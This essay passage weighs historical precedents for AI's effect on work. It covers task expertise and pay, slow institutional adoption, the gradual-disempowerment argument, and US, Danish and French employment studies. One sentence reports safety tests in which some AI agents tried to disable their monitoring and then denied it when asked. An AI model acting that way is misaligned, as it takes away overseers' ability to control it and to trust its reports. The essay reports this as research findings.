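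The argument assumes that a person can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, and that whoever holds a job must be able to do everything in it that a machine doesn't do. For example, if ten people have levels of expertise from 1 to 10, four of them can do a job that combines a task at level 3 with one at level 7. If a machine takes over the level-7 task, eight people can do what remains, and the added competition lowers pay. If it takes over the level-3 task instead, the job still needs someone at level 7, who now spends the whole day on the harder work and produces more.

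In this simple version, taking away the easy task disqualifies nobody. The number of people in the job falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. A fall as large as the one among bookkeeping clerks seems to need a further cause, such as new, harder tasks that some of the old clerks could not do.

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. Because the later descriptions rarely use the same wording, the researchers had software place each description in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no near neighbour in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had none in 1977. They judged the expertise of a task by its vocabulary, assuming that experts use words that are rare in general and belong to a particular field. Occupations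 whose descriptions scored higher tended to pay more.

Pay fell relative to other occupations in jobs that had lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, while employment in those jobs rose. The reverse happened in jobs that had gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, and those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay did not fall.

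Changes in pay might have altered which tasks employers included in a job. Autor and Thompson therefore also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks and no others. This calculation uses only the earlier job descriptions, yet it still predicted what happened to pay and employment. That is good evidence that the pattern is more than a coincidence in two occupations, but it isn't conclusive. Jobs whose routine tasks were simple may have differed in other ways, such as needing more education, which employers were paying more for anyway.

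Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses needed only so much of their work. They rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1. Bessen's history of cotton cloth suggests that demand does not always stay that elastic. If the least skilled clerks left first, average pay would also have risen without any clerk getting a raise. The growth of large shops and warehouses could explain much of the rise in the number of inventory clerks, though it would not by itself explain why their pay fell.

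The distinction also applies to older cases. At the Nautical Almanac Office, machines removed the need to know logarithms, which was the expert part of the job, so Comrie could hire lower-paid staff for the rest. In Autor and Thompson's model, this kind of change raises pay for people who can now enter the occupation and lowers it for those already in it. Automation in the model always increases total output but never makes everyone better off.

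## Whether the precedents apply to artificial intelligence

Large language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns from an enormous body of human writing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used them to draft letters, answer customers and write computer code. Some models now also work as "agents", which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some researchers think the history of writing, print and office machines is a good guide to how these systems will affect mental work. Others think the comparison fails because each earlier tool left people with work that it could not do.

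### Large models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups the models with writing, print and Internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. It also compares the models to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses information about what people want and what things cost to make into one number, and loses most of the detail. A model condenses a vast collection of texts in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

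If they are right, historians of print already know many of the questions to ask. Editors, peer review and libel laws limited the damage from printing, but people had to fight for them and keep revising them. Farrell and colleagues also expect an old conflict between people who produce information and distributors, who want it cheaply. Writers in Renaissance Venice had the same conflict with rival printers. But a pirated book usually still carried its author's name and could make a scholar famous, whereas an answer that a model produces from its training usually names no author.

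This could affect knowledge as well as writers' incomes. Kallel and El Louadi examine a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which a doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI solves the case, the doctor makes less effort and adds less. If a field loses 5 per cent of its shared knowledge each year and people's efforts add 5 units a year, the stock settles at 100 units, where losses equal additions. If AI then halves people's effort, the stock eventually falls to 50 units, though after 14 years it would still be about 75.

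Some evidence supports the first step. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, though some of that discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see. Nobody has measured how much people in general reduce their efforts. In the model, AI also adds nothing to shared knowledge, but by late 2026 it was adding to knowledge in mathematics.

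Farrell and colleagues' article is less reliable on the history of jobs. They write that earlier technologies displaced whole categories of workers, including clerks and human computers. But the number of American clerks rose almost tenfold while offices were buying adding machines and punched-card equipment, and it kept rising for two decades after the first office computers arrived. Many human computers lost their jobs because the war had ended. If AI repeats these precedents, its effect on the total number of jobs should be milder than the article implies, though its effect on the people who hold those jobs now may not be.

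### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast people and organisations can change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how to improve drug testing, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for treating AI as a "normal" technology like electricity.

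The automatic telephone exchange and the office computer are both precedents for slow adoption. AT&T's engineers recommended automatic exchanges for large cities in 1917, but 40 per cent of the company's telephones still had no dial in 1940. The offices that bought computers in the 1950s took almost three years to get from a first study to normal use, which let employers shrink departments with very few layoffs.

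AI has spread faster in one sense, because a chatbot runs on computers that offices already have, while a telephone exchange needed new switches, cables and telephones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most employers in the Danish occupations it studied had already taken steps to introduce chatbots. But using a tool is much easier than reorganising work around it. In the late 1960s, more than ten years after General Electric first ran its payroll on a computer, most companies with computers were still automating one routine task at a time. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that large organisations will change slowly over the next few years. Their argument is weaker for new companies, which have no old organisation to change, and even a slow change can end with very little work for people.

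### Whether people still have a next step up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculator to explain why AI may be different. A person using a calculator has to know which sum to do and why, but AI systems increasingly work that out as well as doing the arithmetic.

The earlier tools left people work that the tools could not do, though the new work often went to different people. ENIAC took over the arithmetic for the paths of artillery shells and created a need for programmers. Iceland's lawbook recorded the law, but lawspeakers still settled the points it left open. A machine could eventually do the adding in an office like de Prony's, but not the work of the mathematicians who chose the formulas.

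By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of this higher work. It had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to, and finding a proof takes at least as much mathematical judgment as choosing a formula. It was also writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so it had taken over much of programming, the occupation that grew up around the first computers.

Checking results is changing too. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but that takes far less time than going through every line of the argument.

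The new proofs count against part of the cultural-technology view. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an early statement of it, said that language models help people find what is already known but are "not innovators themselves". That was a reasonable description at the time, but a proof of an open problem is new knowledge, however much the model learned from human mathematicians.

Farrell and colleagues also say that people can design new goals and that AI systems are very far from being able to do so. The proofs are weaker evidence against this claim, because a system that solves a problem mathematicians have given it has not decided that the problem was worth solving.

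Agents make the division less clear, because a person who gives an agent a task leaves it to work out many smaller aims. In published safety tests, some agents have tried to switch off their monitoring, and some of them then denied it when asked.

A tabulator could jam or tear a card, but it could not loosen the limits its owners had set on its work. The closest historical parallel to an AI agent is an official with discretion, such as Shamash-hazir, the land registrar whom Hammurabi threatened for giving rations to people who did not qualify. In some of these tests the researchers had given the agent a goal that the monitoring interfered with, so the results don't establish that agents have aims of their own. They do suggest that choosing an agent's task does not determine everything it will do, whereas choosing an adding machine's task nearly did.

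Even if people keep complete control over what artificial intelligence is used for, this would not replace much lost work. Deciding what a tool is for gives people power, but it has never employed many of them. In almost all the earlier cases, a few people set the purpose, such as temple administrators, kings, AT&T's engineers or the Admiralty. In New York, a small committee prepared the problems that hundreds of human computers worked on.

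Tasks whose results are hard to check may be a better source of future work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. They had agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Many office jobs include open-ended judgments, such as whether to keep an unreliable supplier. These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly because they expect the systems to improve. If the gap lasts, Autor and Thompson's distinction suggests that pay will hold up best where AI takes over the simpler part of a job.

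### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues look beyond jobs and argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to function. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI could do most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument has six premises, and the historical cases are relevant to five of them.

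| Premise | Historical evidence |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Institutions at Umma fed their workers, though sometimes barely |
| People influence them by voting, buying and striking, and because they depend on human work and judgment | Ottoman sultans who needed scholars' support kept religious books off the press |
| Both kinds of influence weaken if these systems need people less | English courts gave elders' memories less weight once they could demand a charter |
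| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue them more effectively | Scribes at Umma balanced their accounts even when the figures were false |
| Problems in one system spread to the others | Limits on AT&T's profits gave it a reason to buy equipment and ask regulators for higher rates |
| People could permanently lose the power to shape events, and perhaps the means to live | None |

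The English elders are the best example of how the process might work. They kept their right to speak, but the king's lawyers no longer needed them. Great landowners had the power to resist, and in the 1290s they won back the right to rely on ancient custom, but people with less power had no such remedy. Still, the elders lost influence over only one kind of question, and the king still needed them as farmers, neighbours and taxpayers, so their loss was much smaller than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

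Their own main example is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. However, Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their work, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs them.

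Critics can question how much being needed ever helped workers. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes markets and bureaucracies as "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to individuals. The historical cases strongly support this doubt. Umma's institutions depended on the women in their mills but gave most of them about a litre of barley a day. British officials were short of skilled computer staff but kept experienced women out of management.

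Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems' dependence on people set a minimum for how well people were treated, because a system that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse with nobody to run it. This is convincing, but the minimum could be very low. Workers usually did better when they could also put pressure on an employer or find another one. The British co-operative society that brought in machines, for example, offered to compensate its clerks only under pressure. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so AI could weaken this protection too.

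The different systems might also hold one another in check. In sixteenth-century Europe, a printer in one city could often publish what the authorities in another had banned. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one system can corrupt another as easily as correct it, citing the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes. They are also doubtful about redistribution. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

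This last objection seems too pessimistic for a country with working elections, at least at first, because voters who live on public payments have a strong reason to defend them. It is more serious for countries without elections. The mechanism in the overall argument is real, and the charters and elders are small-scale examples of it. We can't judge from history how likely the final outcome is, because no society has stopped needing most of its people's mental work.

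Good employment figures would not refute the argument either. In one simplified scenario in the paper, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do them all.

### Employment since 2022

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do or help with many of its tasks. Several teams have looked for changes in exposed occupations and reached different conclusions, even though they have much better records than historians have for clerks or copyists.

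Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

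The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and basic pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the difference between the groups began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They therefore call their findings early descriptive signs and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

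Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used American household surveys from June to August 2026. They found that unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

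Both American studies could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a waiter lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Similarly, many young women in cities with new dial exchanges found restaurant work. Fairlie and Wu's unemployment figures do not show how many graduates have taken jobs they would once have turned down.

Two Danish studies are harder to reconcile. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. They found that workers reported benefits from chatbots and that new AI-related tasks were common, but found no effect on earnings or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, from the same project, rules out effects larger than 2 per cent after two years, even in early-career jobs. Some workers had changed occupation, but with no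 overall change in hours or pay.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. It compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger than others. After two years, employment at the adopters was 6 per cent further below trend than at other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 per cent. Adopters' employment was 25 per cent below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. The adopters had hired fewer people rather than laying off staff, and wages did not change.

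Timing explains part of the disagreement, because Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop before much of this gap opened. Firm size may explain more. Bonin and colleagues found the effect only in firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, so a study that included many people at large employers could easily miss it. Small firms may be quicker to change how they work, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But small firms that took up AI as early as 2023 may also have been unusual in other ways, such as already planning to manage with fewer people.

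According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, suggested that the people these firms did not hire had found work elsewhere, because total employment in Denmark had not clearly changed. This may be true, but total employment is poor evidence for it because, as Bonin and colleagues point out, the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect the national figure. That figure would have looked much the same if many of the people they did not hire had found no work. Feigenbaum and Gross had better grounds for a similar conclusion about young women, because they could see which other occupations had grown in each city.

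Bonin and colleagues also attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's exposed industries to firms adopting AI. The American gap of 19 per cent comes from comparing occupations by what AI could do in them. If other causes matter as much in the United States, AI may account for only a small part of the gap.

*Generative AI*, a Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), reports that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France has also fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending as well, so part of the fall may be because people are staying in their jobs and leaving fewer vacancies. Firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people overall than other firms.

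These studies most likely mean that AI has begun to reduce hiring of young people for some office jobs, and that its effect on total employment is still too small to detect. This is more like what happened to boys who could no longer start in a railway's ledger department than what happened to older telephone operators, whom the dial harmed after they had made a career of the job. The American and Danish records end in August 2026 or earlier, so they don't show the effects of systems released since then.

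Fewer openings for young people could also affect what they choose to learn. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will spend less time and money learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would leave fewer trained people even in fields where employers still wanted them.
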